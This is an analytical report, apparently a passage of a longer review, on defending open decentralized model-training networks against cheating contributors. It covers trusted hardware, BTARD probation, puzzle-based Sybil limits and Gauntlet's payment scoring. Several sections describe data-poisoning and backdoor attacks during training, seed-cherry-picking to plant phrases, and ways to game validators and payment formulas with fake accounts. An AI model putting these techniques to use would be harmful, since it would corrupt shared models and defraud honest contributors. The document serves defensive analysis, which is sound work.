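Trusted hardware has far less overhead. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The chip measures the software when it starts and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The network can then confirm that a contributor's machine is running the agreed training program before sending it any work. This goes further than Pluralis's software check at admission, because the hardware keeps protecting the program after the machine has joined.

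Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows training on a machine with eight B200 GPUs, the minimum for Covenant-72B. Each training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, an increase of 13%. A second model, which uses only part of its network for each token, slowed by 11%. With 8-bit arithmetic, the 41-billion-parameter model slowed by 24%. All the slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs, since the calculations ran at full speed.

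Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a stake in the technology, and they tested only one machine. They did not measure traffic between machines, where the protection blocks the fast direct transfers that data centres use. Losing those transfers should matter less to a network whose contributors upload one compressed file every 20 minutes. Their figures for running finished models range from under 1% to nearly 40%, depending on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found delays of 21% to 30% on an older GPU. A network would need to measure its own setup before relying on any one figure.

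Neither benchmark tested whether the protection can be broken. Cloud customers use trusted hardware to protect themselves from whoever runs the data centre, but in an open network the suspected cheat owns the machine and has time to take it apart. An owner who extracts a signing key could produce valid signatures for work that was never done. The network also has to trust the chip manufacturer and turn away anyone whose hardware lacks the feature.

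The table orders the methods roughly by cost. Costs are relative to doing the work once without any check.

| Method | Extra cost | What a pass establishes | Who or what must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | Small; verifiers can run on ordinary processors | Messages between stages look normal | The verifiers and most machines at each stage |
| TOPLOC | As little as 1% for each answer checked | The agreed model processed the text | The verifier |
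| Random audit | 5% at a 5% audit rate | The audited tasks were correct within the tolerance | The auditor |
| Trusted hardware | 11–24% for training | The agreed program ran | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Verde with two providers | About 230% for a 1-billion-parameter model on an A100 | The result is exactly right | At least one provider, and the referee |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 100,000% for LoRA | The specified calculation is correct | The cryptography |

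### What correct computation leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that a contributor ran the calculation the network specified, so it doesn't reveal poisoned data in the agreed dataset. If contributors may supply their own text, an attacker can add poisoned text and prove that they trained on it correctly.

A network can at least record which dataset it agreed on and require each proof to refer to that record. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a model's developer commits to the training data and the model, and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later request a proof that the data or the model has some property. This would let them search private data for poison, but only if they know what to look for.

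Training and text generation also use random numbers, and a contributor who chooses the seed (the number from which a computer generates the rest) can choose among many correct results. Suppose an attacker wants a phrase that the model includes in 1% of its answers. If the attacker generates 300 answers with different seeds, there is a 95% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and the attacker can submit only that one. The model did write that answer, so it passes any check of the calculation. To prevent this, the network has to set the seed itself and keep it secret until the contributor can no longer change anything else. It must also stop contributors from discarding results they dislike by pretending that their machines have crashed.

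Strict verification also rejects improvements. A Templar-1B contributor who improved on the standard script would fail an audit by recomputation because the result wouldn't match, even though the same audit would pass someone who followed a mediocre recipe exactly. A network could approve several recipes and have contributors declare which one they used, but it would still miss improvements that weren't in any approved recipe.

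## Can newcomers earn trust by working first?

Where accounts are free to create, a contributor who fails an audit can come back under another name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call this whitewashing, and list it with Sybil attacks and dishonest feedback as a threat to reputation systems. A network can make bans more effective by giving accounts something to lose, such as better treatment for those with a good record. But then it has to treat new accounts worse than old ones, even when the newcomer is honest.

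### Why newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation is possible when people can change their names for free. In their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is using it. After each period, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

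If names were permanent, the players could cooperate nearly all the time by punishing anyone who had just cheated. If new names are free, a player can cheat, collect 2 points instead of 1, and return in the next period as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. If a large group threatened to stop cooperating for good after a single offence, cooperation would soon end for everyone, because somebody would cheat by accident or for fun.

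In a sturdier arrangement, veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this as their dues. Anyone who cheats and then changes names has to go through this again, which removes the gain from cheating. The average payoff falls from 1 point per period to 1 − α/(2 − α). If players stay for ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and the payoff is about 0.95, so each player loses about half a point in total.

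Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where a few players make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do much better than one where newcomers start at a disadvantage. Veterans must do enough better than newcomers to have a reason to keep their identities, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to give veterans what newcomers lose. Online traders of Magic cards had a similar custom, in which traders without a reputation sent their cards first and risked getting nothing back.

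Charging a fee for each new name serves the same purpose, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. Suppose a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 points, and a rich player values money a hundredth as much as a poor one. A fee equivalent to 10 points for the poor player is equivalent to only 0.1 for the rich player, which is less than the extra point from cheating once. A fee high enough to deter the rich player would be equivalent to at least 100 points for the poor one, who would stay away because that is more than cooperation is worth.

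Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent name per community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and then signs the new name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary knows that the person has a name but not which one. This protects privacy better than an ordinary certificate, but the network still depends on someone to check identities.

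### Scores that fake accounts can raise

Many reputation systems calculate scores from what accounts report about one another. Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no such system can resist Sybil attacks if it is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of reports and not on which accounts they concern. An attacker can create a fake copy of every account in the network and have the copies report on one another exactly as the originals do. The copy of the most trusted account is then in the same position as the original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score.

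Asymmetric rules calculate trust from one participant's point of view. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such rules resist fakes, and Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, also treats such personal scores as necessary. One such rule, maximum flow, treats trust like water in pipes. Suppose Alice trusts Bob up to 5 points and Bob trusts an attacker up to 2. The attacker's 100 fakes can vouch for one another without limit, but none can receive more than 2 points of trust from Alice, because all of it must pass through the pipe from Bob to the attacker.

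Personal scores are awkward for a training run because they give each contributor a different list of whom to trust, and contributors have to agree on which updates to average or their copies of the model will drift apart. They could all adopt the organiser's point of view, but that makes the organiser a central authority. Maximum flow also limits each fake separately, so a network that gave a place to every account with 2 points would admit all 100 fakes. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol with the same weakness. It limits the damage each malicious user can do, but an operator who passes for 1,000 users could do up to 1,000 times as much.

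A validator can often check a contributor's gradient by recomputing it. A training network can therefore build an account's record from checked work instead of other accounts' opinions. This is an advantage over an online market, where nobody can replay a sale to find out whether the seller was honest.

### Spending a good name

Even an accurate record deters only people who want to keep it. Suppose a new account must do 100 rounds of unpaid work, each costing $8 in electricity and hardware. With the 5% audit rate from the earlier example, a free-rider fakes 19 rounds on average before being caught, which saves $152. Replacing the account costs $800, so the free-rider loses money by cheating. But a saboteur who values a backdoor at $10,000 would be willing to lose the account to insert one.

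An attacker can behave perfectly until the day of the attack. A thousand honest rounds don't show that the next will be honest, and they make the attack easier if the network checks trusted accounts less often. Friedman and Resnick note that players who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go, because a bad reputation can no longer hurt them. A training run has a planned end, so reputations lose much of their value in the last rounds unless they carry over to the next run.

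An impatient attacker can buy an old account, and the price should not be much more than the cost of ageing a new one. Friedman and Resnick mention, in connection with work by Tadelis, that the prospect of a sale also gives owners a reason to behave well until they sell, because nobody will pay much for an account with a bad reputation. But the buyer can still misuse the account after the sale.

### How BTARD finds false gradients

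BTARD, Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol for training on a shared public dataset, limits the harm an update can do in one step and bans contributors whose work fails a random check. It needs no trusted server. Every contributor holds the whole model, and each step works roughly like this:

1. Each contributor computes a gradient on examples that a public random seed selects, so anyone else can repeat the calculation.
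2. Each cuts its gradient into as many parts as there are contributors and broadcasts a hash of every part. It can't change the numbers later without breaking the match.
3. Each contributor receives the same part from all the others and combines them with CenteredClip, which limits how far any one update can pull the result. It broadcasts a hash of the result before sending it out.
4. The contributors jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control.
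5. They use this number to test the combined result. If it is correct, the clipped differences between the updates and the result add up to zero. Exchanging all the differences would take too much traffic, so each contributor projects its own onto the same random direction and broadcasts the single number that comes out. These numbers must also add up to zero.
6. The random number also selects m validators and m contributors to check. Each validator recomputes one contributor's gradient instead of computing its own in the next step.
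7. If a validator reports a false gradient, all the others recompute it and compare it with the hashes from step 2. They ban the contributor if the gradient was false, and the accuser if it was correct.

The last rule penalises false accusations, but some offences leave no evidence. If one contributor claims that another never sent its file, the others can't tell which of them is lying. BTARD therefore lets any contributor remove another by giving up its own place. If seven out of 16 contributors are malicious and one of them removes an honest contributor this way, six of the remaining 14 are malicious. The attackers' share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%, so a minority can't use this rule to become a majority.

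The chance of catching a contributor who sends a false gradient is roughly

m(1 − δ)/n

where n is the number of contributors, m is the number of validators and δ is the malicious share. The draw selects a given contributor for checking with probability m/n, and its validator is honest with probability 1 − δ. With 16 contributors, one validator and seven attackers, the chance is 1 × (9/16)/16, or about 3.5% per dishonest step. An attacker sends about 28 false gradients on average before an honest validator catches it, but one that cheats only once escapes 96.5% of the time.

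The odds of catching each remaining attacker improve as others are banned. Once six of the seven attackers are gone, the last one works alongside nine honest contributors and has a 9% chance of being caught at each dishonest step.

### Seven attackers among sixteen machines

Gorbunov and colleagues first tested BTARD on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with the CIFAR-10 photographs. Seven of the 16 machines behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. The attackers tried several methods:

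- reversing their gradients and enlarging them 1,000 times;
- sending enormous updates in one shared random direction;
- training on wrong labels;
- sending gradients from 1,000 steps earlier;
- sending a reversed version of the average honest gradient, as in the attack by Xie and colleagues;
- staying within the normal spread of honest updates, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues.

The bans usually came within 150 steps. That fits the formula, which gives one validator about a 97% chance of catching all seven by then, even if the odds did not improve along the way. Starting the attack at step 10,000 or attacking only occasionally made no significant difference.

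With strong clipping and two validators, the model quickly regained its earlier accuracy after every attack. The validators used one-eighth of the computing power. One validator was enough against every attack except the one that stayed within the normal spread. CenteredClip and two kinds of median, tested with a trusted server but no validators, failed against most of the attacks. Without any attackers, final accuracy was 0.6% lower with strong clipping than with plain averaging.

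A second test used ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, again with seven attackers among 16 machines but with only one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been trained to the same loss from scratch. This test omitted the two hidden attacks because they would have required an extra exchange of gradients at every step. The result with two validators therefore comes from the image classification test, which used a small model and included the hidden attacks.

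None of the tests included a backdoor. In the ALBERT test, each machine processed 256 text samples per step. Attackers lasted an average of 28 dishonest steps before being banned, long enough for each to have replaced about 7,000 samples. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, although those documents were longer than the samples in a typical ALBERT batch and their training did not clip updates. A ban also does not remove the attacker's earlier updates from the model.

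Some of the convergence theorems for the variant of BTARD used with ALBERT cover fewer attackers than the experiments did. They assume that attackers make up at most 15% of the contributors who are not validating. With 16 contributors and one validator, that allows two attackers, while the experiments had seven.

### A probation period

In its basic form, BTARD starts with a list of contributors that can only shrink. Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation period so that strangers can join during a run. A newcomer starts with an empty public record. At each step, it computes a gradient on the examples assigned to it and adds a signed hash of the result to its record. Randomly selected validators recompute some of these gradients and either approve them or accuse the newcomer.

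During probation, the network checks the newcomer's gradients but does not use them to change the model. The newcomer also can't combine other contributors' updates or serve as a validator. It becomes trusted once validators have approved T of its entries, provided it has reported at every step. After that, it must keep reporting. A single missing or false entry gets it banned.

The network examines at most half as many newcomers as it has trusted contributors, and the rest wait in a queue. Without this limit, an attacker could register thousands of accounts, and validators would rarely have time to check anyone else.

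A newcomer needs about T × n/(m(1 − δ)) steps to collect T approvals from honest validators, where n is the number of contributors, m is the number of validators and δ is the malicious share of contributors. With 16 contributors, seven of them malicious, two validators and T set at ten, that is 142 steps. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend choosing T so that the model can recover from an attack and make some progress before the same attacker can return. In their tests with seven attackers, a probation lasting 10% of the run was more than three times as long as the longest recovery. When about 20% of contributors were malicious, 1% of the run was enough.

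Probation ties influence to computing power because an operator can't use the same work for two accounts. Each account gets different examples and must publish the hash of its gradient before anyone knows which accounts the validators will check. If an attacker splits one GPU's time evenly between two accounts, each account has a correct gradient ready for only half of its checks, so its chance of passing ten checks is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. A single account with all of the GPU's time would have passed.

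In general, if the attacker spends a share p of the GPU's time on one account and the rest on another, the expected number of trusted accounts is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

For any T above 1, this is highest when one account gets all the time. By the same reasoning, an attacker with a tenth of the network's identical machines can register a million accounts but should expect to get only about a tenth of the trusted places. The tests run at every step and never end, which comes close to meeting Douceur's requirement that a network test everyone at once.

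By Friedman and Resnick's standard, probation is a wasteful form of dues, because the newcomer's work is discarded and no veteran benefits from it. The same kind of gradient helps train the model only after the newcomer is admitted.

### Gaps in the proportional rule

Gorbunov and colleagues describe probation as a heuristic and do not prove that training converges in a network that strangers can join. They also identify several ways to gain a little more influence than the attacker's hardware should allow.

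An attacker can try to get two accounts trusted by splitting one GPU between them. If the network requires ten approvals, both accounts become trusted in about one in a million attempts. The attacker can keep trying, so the network has to set the number of required approvals, T, high enough to make the chance of success negligible.

Dishonest validators also save work by approving entries without recomputing them. In the 16-machine example with two validators, checking takes an eighth of each account's time. An attacker with seven machines who skipped all the checking would have almost enough spare capacity for one more account. Keeping attackers below half of the accounts therefore requires keeping them somewhat below half of the hardware.

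A banned operator can return by serving another probation. If a run has 25,000 steps and probation takes 10% of them, an attacker with one machine can return at most nine or ten times. If it submits 28 false gradients each time, it would cheat in about 1% of the steps. That may do little general damage, but some backdoors need fewer poisoned steps.

Probation does not stop an attacker who can afford to do more honest work than everyone else combined. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributors per round, so an operator with 17 sets of the required hardware could have earned a majority under BTARD's rules by computing every gradient correctly during probation. Once the operator held most of the trusted accounts, it could have corrupted the average gradient despite CenteredClip and outvoted honest contributors in disputes.

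Private data are a different obstacle, because a validator can't recompute a hospital's gradient without its patient records, and giving validators the records would defeat the purpose of training without sharing them. BTARD also can't easily accept text that contributors choose themselves, as they do on Templar-1B, unless contributors publish it before the draw. If two accounts are allowed to use the same text, both can submit the same gradient.

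BTARD also compares hashes, so like Verde it works only if honest machines produce identical numbers, which slows training when their GPUs differ.

Probation would also be long in a run like Covenant-72B. With 17 contributors, two honest validators and ten approvals required, it would last about 85 rounds, or 30 hours. A newcomer would have to run at least eight expensive GPUs throughout, while its work had no effect on the model. Honest operators might accept this for a run lasting months, but it would deter anyone who could spare a machine only for a weekend.

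### Puzzles and computing contests

Other protocols require newcomers to do computational work but don't require validators to repeat the training. *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) proposes SyDeLP, which makes every contributor solve a puzzle before submitting an update. *Decentralized AI*, Liberman's white paper for the company Product Science, proposes regular contests that measure each operator's computing power.

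| Entry test | When an account pays | Does the work help the model? |
|---|---|---|
| BTARD probation | At every step, before and after admission | Only after admission |
| SyDeLP | Every round, with a growing discount for good behaviour | No |
| Liberman's contest | For about 10 minutes per cycle, for example once a day | No, but the machine is free for useful work in between |

SyDeLP's puzzle is a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps must run one after another, so extra processors can't speed up a single puzzle. Anyone can check the answer quickly. The input includes the contributor's public key, their signature on the update and the latest block of a blockchain. A solution therefore works for only one account in one round, and nobody can prepare it in advance.

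Verifiers discard updates without a valid solution and pass the rest through a robust aggregation rule. If the rule selects an account's update, the account's score Φ rises by one. If not, the score falls by one, though never below zero. The difficulty of the next puzzle is

D × ((R − α)/(R − 1))^Φ

where D is the initial difficulty, R is the number of rounds in the run and α sets the size of the discount. With α at 1, there is no discount. With 100 rounds and α at 2, an account that behaves well throughout ends up with puzzles about 37% as hard as the first.

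The discount also helps a patient attacker, who can run honest-looking accounts and use the computation saved to add more. Mosqueda González and colleagues chose the formula to limit this growth. An attacker who can solve P puzzles per round at the initial difficulty can have at most αP accounts by the end. With P at 20 and α at 2, the attacker starts with 20 accounts, adds one about every five rounds and finishes with at most 40, so the aggregation rule has to withstand 40 fake accounts.

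This guarantee assumes that the attacker's computing power is fixed and that the network knows a safe upper limit for it. An owner can't move a discount from one key to another, but can still sell the key itself. The puzzle may also measure the wrong resource for AI training. Each puzzle has to be solved step by step, so an attacker could solve many at once on ordinary processor cores without the GPUs needed to train a model.

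The experiment tested the aggregation rule more than the puzzles. It used 100 participants, 100 rounds and a small model that learned to recognise spam text messages. Thirty-three participants were malicious, and the researchers set the aggregation rule, Multi-Krum, to expect 40. Because the number of attackers was fixed, the test did not show whether the puzzles would limit that number. The researchers have not yet tested the blockchain or an attacker who builds up accounts through the discount.

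In most of the tests, SyDeLP performed about as well as training without an attack. SybilWall, one of the two rival defences, could not counter the poisoning effectively. No defence worked when each fake account trained its own model on reversed labels. In that test, the F1 score, which combines how much spam a model finds with how often its spam warnings are right, fell almost to zero. SyDeLP can work with private data because nobody has to recompute the updates, but this also means it cannot prove that an account that solved its puzzle trained honestly.

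Liberman's contest, called a Sprint, starts at the same moment for every operator. A shared random number is used to generate a target output and a network that resembles a language model, with about 2.3 billion random parameters. Each operator feeds the network random inputs derived from their own public key and looks for outputs close to the target. About one input in 900 succeeds. The number of successes measures how many times the operator's machines ran the network, and so how much computing power they have.

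Checking the result takes much less computation than producing it. An operator who runs 900,000 inputs finds about 1,000 that work, and a verifier needs to run only those 1,000. The operator's voting weight is proportional to the number of successes and lasts until the next contest. Splitting the machines among several accounts doesn't help, because the total number of successes stays the same.

The contest wastes little energy because it takes only 10 minutes a day, or 0.7% of the time. But because it is so short, an attacker who can rent machines by the minute could cheaply rent a large number for the contest, return them and keep the votes for the rest of the day. Liberman's rules reduce or withhold rewards for operators who don't do their share of the later work, but a saboteur may not care about the money. BTARD avoids this problem because a trusted account has to keep computing at every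 step.

Liberman also proposes a reputation system, designed mainly for machines that answer users' questions. Other operators check all of a newcomer's answers at first. On a busy network, the share they check falls steadily to 1% over 30 days of honest work. The newcomer gives up half the reward for each checked answer, which adds up to about a week's income in dues over the first month. These dues go to the operators who do the checking rather than being wasted, as Friedman and Resnick recommend.

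An operator caught cheating loses the rewards for that cycle and starts again with no reputation. But audits become rarer as an account builds an honest record, which favours anyone who behaves well before attacking. A month-old account that gives ten false answers has about a 10% chance of being caught, whereas a newcomer's first false answer would go straight to a checker. BTARD's validators check veterans at random throughout the run, so a long honest record doesn't lower the chance of a check.

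## How should contributors be paid when one of them may hold many accounts?

Probation and computing contests limit how many accounts an operator can run on its hardware. A payment rule can instead remove the financial motive for running several. If ten accounts together earn no more than one would, an operator who only wants money has no reason to open more than one. Economists call a set of rules false-name-proof if nobody benefits from taking part under more than one name.

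The term "false-name" comes from research on auctions, where a bidder can profit by posing as several. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example with two items and a rule that charges each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Alice offers $100 for the pair. Bob values the pair at $80, so an honest bid loses. But if he bids $80 for each item under a different name, together the two names outbid Alice. Each name pays $20, because $20 plus the other name's $80 matches Alice's $100. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) proved that no auction of several items can be false-name-proof and also always give the items to the people who value them most.

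An operator in a training network can split its machines among several accounts, or submit the same work from all of them. Ideally, neither would earn the operator more than one honest account.

### Equal and proportional pay

Paying equally for every acceptable update works badly when one operator can hold many accounts. In the earlier example with ten operators, one of them raised its income from $10 to about $53 a round by registering nine more accounts and submitting copies of its own update from them.

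A quality threshold doesn't fix this, and it can reward people who do no work. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) tests a system that pays an equal share to everyone whose update passes a fixed threshold. To protect privacy, the system reveals only whether each update passed. Thirty participants, including five free-riders, trained a small image classifier. Late in training, random noise regularly passed the threshold and earned as much as honest work.

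Checking identities would help, but the network would have to check nearly everyone. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a result that it is both necessary and sufficient for the organiser to ask at least two accounts to identify themselves in every group that one person could profitably be running. Under equal pay, any two paid accounts form such a group, so the network would need to check every account it pays.

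Pay could instead depend on a score raised to some power c. Suppose an account's score is the number of GPUs behind it, and an operator and a rival have four GPUs each. The rival uses one account, and the operator uses either one or four.

| c | Rule | Operator's share with one account | With four accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal pay per account | 50% | 80% |
| ½ | Proportional to the square root of the score | 50% | 67% |
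| 1 | Proportional to the score | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Proportional to the square of the score | 50% | 20% |

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) analyses rules for dividing rewards among Bitcoin miners, who compete by running hash calculations. It proves that paying in proportion to computing power is the only rule that hands out the whole reward, charges nobody, ignores miners' names, and gives miners no reason to split their machines across accounts or pool them with others. Paying in proportion to the square of each account's computing power also discourages splitting, but it rewards pooling. If two operators with two GPUs each face a rival with four GPUs in one account, they earn 33% of the reward between them with separate accounts and 50% with a joint one.

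The proof assumes that miners care only about their average income. Bitcoin gives each reward to a single winner, so a small miner may wait years for one, and most people prefer a steady income. Chen and colleagues show that if miners dislike risk, no rule that ignores names and stays within its budget can prevent both splitting and pooling, unless it pays nothing. Dividing each reward among all miners in fixed proportions removes the risk and solves the problem.

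Some training networks have moved towards proportional pay. Another project on Bittensor, the blockchain that hosted Templar-1B, used to give the whole reward to the winner, which is like making c extremely large. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes its replacement, which pays contributors in proportion to their work.

Proportional pay is false-name-proof only if nobody can claim the same work twice. Bitcoin ensures this by making each solution depend on the miner's public key, so a solution found for one account is worthless to another. A training update is not tied to an account in this way. An operator who can pass off one machine's update as the work of four accounts will quadruple its measured work and so increase its pay.

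### Paying for the improvement

A network could try to make copies worthless by paying each account for the improvement it adds. The simplest version compares a model trained on everyone's contributions with one trained without that account's. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) points out that if two sellers offer identical data, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero even if the data are valuable. Copying therefore earns nothing, but a saboteur could copy a rival's data to wipe out the rival's pay.

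The Shapley value, a standard way to divide the proceeds of joint work, is fairer to people whose contributions overlap. A participant's share is the improvement they make when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. If two sellers offer identical datasets worth $60, whoever joins first is credited with the full $60, so each seller averages $30. But if one of them sells the same data under two names, each of the three accounts averages $20. That seller collects $40, and the honest seller's share falls from $30 to $20.

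*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same thing happens whenever contributions have diminishing returns. In the paper's example, a contributor improves the result by 3 points when working alone, by 2 on average when one other participant is already there, and by 1 when two are. Its Shapley value is 2. Adding one copy raises its total pay to 2⅓, and according to the paper's formula, ten accounts would collect about 2.8. As the contributor adds more copies, the total approaches 3, which is what it would be paid if it had no competition.

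*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment in which two parties trained a classifier for the digits 0, 2 and 8. One party had 0s and 8s, and the other had 2s and 8s. As the second party added up to four copies of itself, its combined Shapley pay rose and the honest party's fell. A modified payment rule removed the gain from copying.

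Han and colleagues also studied the Banzhaf value, which is the average improvement a participant makes when added to each possible group of the others. Adding one copy of a participant leaves the owner's total pay unchanged, and further copies reduce it. With k added copies, the total is (k + 1)/2ᵏ times the original, so three accounts earn 75% as much as one, and four earn half as much. However, Banzhaf payments don't necessarily add up to the value of the joint work, so a network would have to rescale them or run a surplus or deficit.

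Operators can also gain by registering machines that depend on one another under separate names. Suppose a model has three stages, all of them essential, and one operator runs two stages while another runs the third. The Shapley value gives each operator half of the income. If the first operator registers its two stages as separate accounts, each of the three accounts gets a third, and that operator's share rises to two-thirds. Conitzer and Yokoo, who discuss this example in general terms, consider paying for each resource regardless of who owns it. This removes the gain from splitting but gives owners a reason to hide spare machines. Suppose a model has two essential stages, and one owner has two machines that can each run the second. Each machine earns a sixth of the income, so the owner gets a third, but hiding one machine raises the owner's share to half.

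Computing exact Shapley values would also be impractical for a training round. With 20 updates, the network would have to measure the loss for over a million combinations. IOTA includes a scheme that estimates contributions from samples instead.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet, the payment system that Lidin and colleagues built for Templar-1B, avoids these combinations by testing one update at a time. In each round, the validator picks a few accounts at random, applies each one's update to its own copy of the model, and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample of text D:

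LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, Δ is the update, L is the loss and β is the size of the test step. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. A single update is noisier than the average of many, so the validator takes a smaller step than in training. Larger steps often made the loss rise and gave inconsistent rankings.

These scores vary so much between rounds that comparing accounts' scores from different rounds would be misleading. Within a single round, however, better updates usually scored higher. Gauntlet therefore treats each test as a match between the chosen accounts and feeds their ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The resulting LossRating lets the validator compare accounts that it rarely tests together.

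A second test is meant to catch copying. Each account receives its own portion of text for the round and must include it in training. The validator measures the update's effect both on this assigned text and on random text, and keeps a running average of which one improved more:

μ_new = γ × μ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

The sign is +1 if the assigned text improved more and −1 if the random text did, and γ sets how slowly the average changes. An honest contributor whose assigned text improves more in 75% of tests has a μ of about 0.5. If someone copies a stranger's file, their own assigned text improves no more than the random text on average, so the +1s and −1s cancel out and μ stays near zero.

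These loss tests take a lot of computation, so Gauntlet also runs quick checks on a larger group of accounts. An update must arrive in the right format and within a short window at the end of the round. Each contributor also sends two numbers from each block of its model's parameters, and the validator compares them with its own:

SyncScore = (1/αN) × Σ |validator's parameter − contributor's parameter|

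N is the number of parameters compared and α is the learning rate. Templar-1B used only the sign of each number in the combined update, so every parameter moved by exactly α in each round. Dividing by α therefore shows roughly how many steps the contributor's copy has drifted from the validator's. An account fails if the score is above 3. Each failed quick check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its original value.

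The two main results combine into one number, PeerScore = μ × LossRating. To get an account's share of the pay, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score in the network, squares the result, and divides by the total for all accounts:

share = (PeerScore − lowest PeerScore)² / Σ (PeerScore − lowest PeerScore)²

If three accounts score 2, 3 and 5, their differences from the lowest score are 0, 1 and 3. Squaring these gives 0, 1 and 9, so the shares are 0%, 10% and 90%. Several validators can score the same contributors, and the blockchain combines their results.

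Subtracting the lowest score can let an operator raise its pay by adding a fake account, a problem Lidin and colleagues don't discuss. If the middle operator in this example adds an account with a score of 0, the differences for the real accounts become 2, 3 and 5. The middle operator's share rises from 10% to 24%, and the leader's share falls. New accounts start at zero, so a busy network may always have an idle account that already sets the minimum at zero. But an account whose updates consistently do worse on its assigned text than on random text has a negative μ. Under the published formula, an operator could run one such account to push the minimum below zero.

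Payment and training use the scores differently. In training, the G accounts with the highest scores each get a weight of 1/G in the shared update, and the rest get none. Lidin and colleagues wanted a few contributors with a lot of computing power, and others ready to replace any that became unreliable.

### What the first live run tested

Templar-1B ran for 20,000 rounds with G set to 15, and the validators could test five accounts' updates per round. The standard script used about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round, but a single H100, a data-centre GPU, could process more in that time. The table compares the finished model with two others of similar size on common-sense and school science questions.

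| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0% | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0% | 71.9% | 58.9% |
| DeMo, the compression method Templar-1B used | 100 billion | 48.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

Templar-1B did about as well as the AdamW model, although it may have trained on considerably more text. The DeMo model is less comparable because it trained on a different dataset.

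Lidin and colleagues also ran a controlled simulation with three contributors. One processed the standard 400,000 tokens per round, another processed 800,000, and the third paused for three rounds early on and then continued from an outdated copy of the model. The contributor that processed 800,000 tokens soon had the highest LossRating, and the outdated one fell behind. None of them copied another's work, ran several accounts or tried to damage the model, so the simulation supports using LossRating to reward effort but doesn't test Gauntlet against a Sybil attack.

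The live run can't fill this gap because nobody knows which accounts shared an operator or how many contributors tried to cheat. Lidin and colleagues say that rescaling updates to the same size greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine contributors, but they give no figures.

### When does one large account earn more?

Gauntlet squares the scores to encourage operators to combine their machines under one account. Lidin and colleagues give the example of someone with ten GPUs, who should use all ten to produce one excellent update rather than register ten accounts. Whether a single account pays better depends on how quickly the score rises with computing power.

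The condition follows from the published payment formula, although Lidin and colleagues don't derive it. Suppose an account's score grows as (GPUs)ᵃ and its pay as scoreᶜ. Suppose also that the lowest score is zero and other contributors' scores stay fixed. One account with n GPUs then has a weight of nᵃᶜ in the division of pay, while n accounts with one GPU each have a combined weight of n. The single account earns more only if ac > 1, which requires a > ½ when c = 2.

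For an operator with ten GPUs, facing other accounts with a combined weight of 90, the shares would be:

| a | One account with ten GPUs | Ten accounts with one GPU each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 10% |
| ½ | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 10% |

Lidin and colleagues didn't measure a, and it may be too low for squaring to discourage splitting. The validator also uses only the signs when it tests an update, so every update takes a step of the same size, and a better update scores higher because its direction is more accurate. Training on n times as much text shrinks the random part of an update by a factor of √n. While noise dominates, a small step then lowers the loss by about √n times as much, and this gain grows more slowly as the noise disappears. If the score were proportional to the fall in loss, a would be at most ½, and squaring would at best remove the gain from splitting work across accounts,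 without penalising it.

But the LossRating depends on who beats whom, so a small, reliable advantage can become a large gap in ratings. In the simulation, doubling the amount of text was enough to put a contributor clearly ahead. For an operator in the middle of the field, a may therefore be well above ½. For one that already wins every comparison, a is close to zero, because more GPUs can't raise it above first place. That operator would earn more by using the extra GPUs to run a second account.

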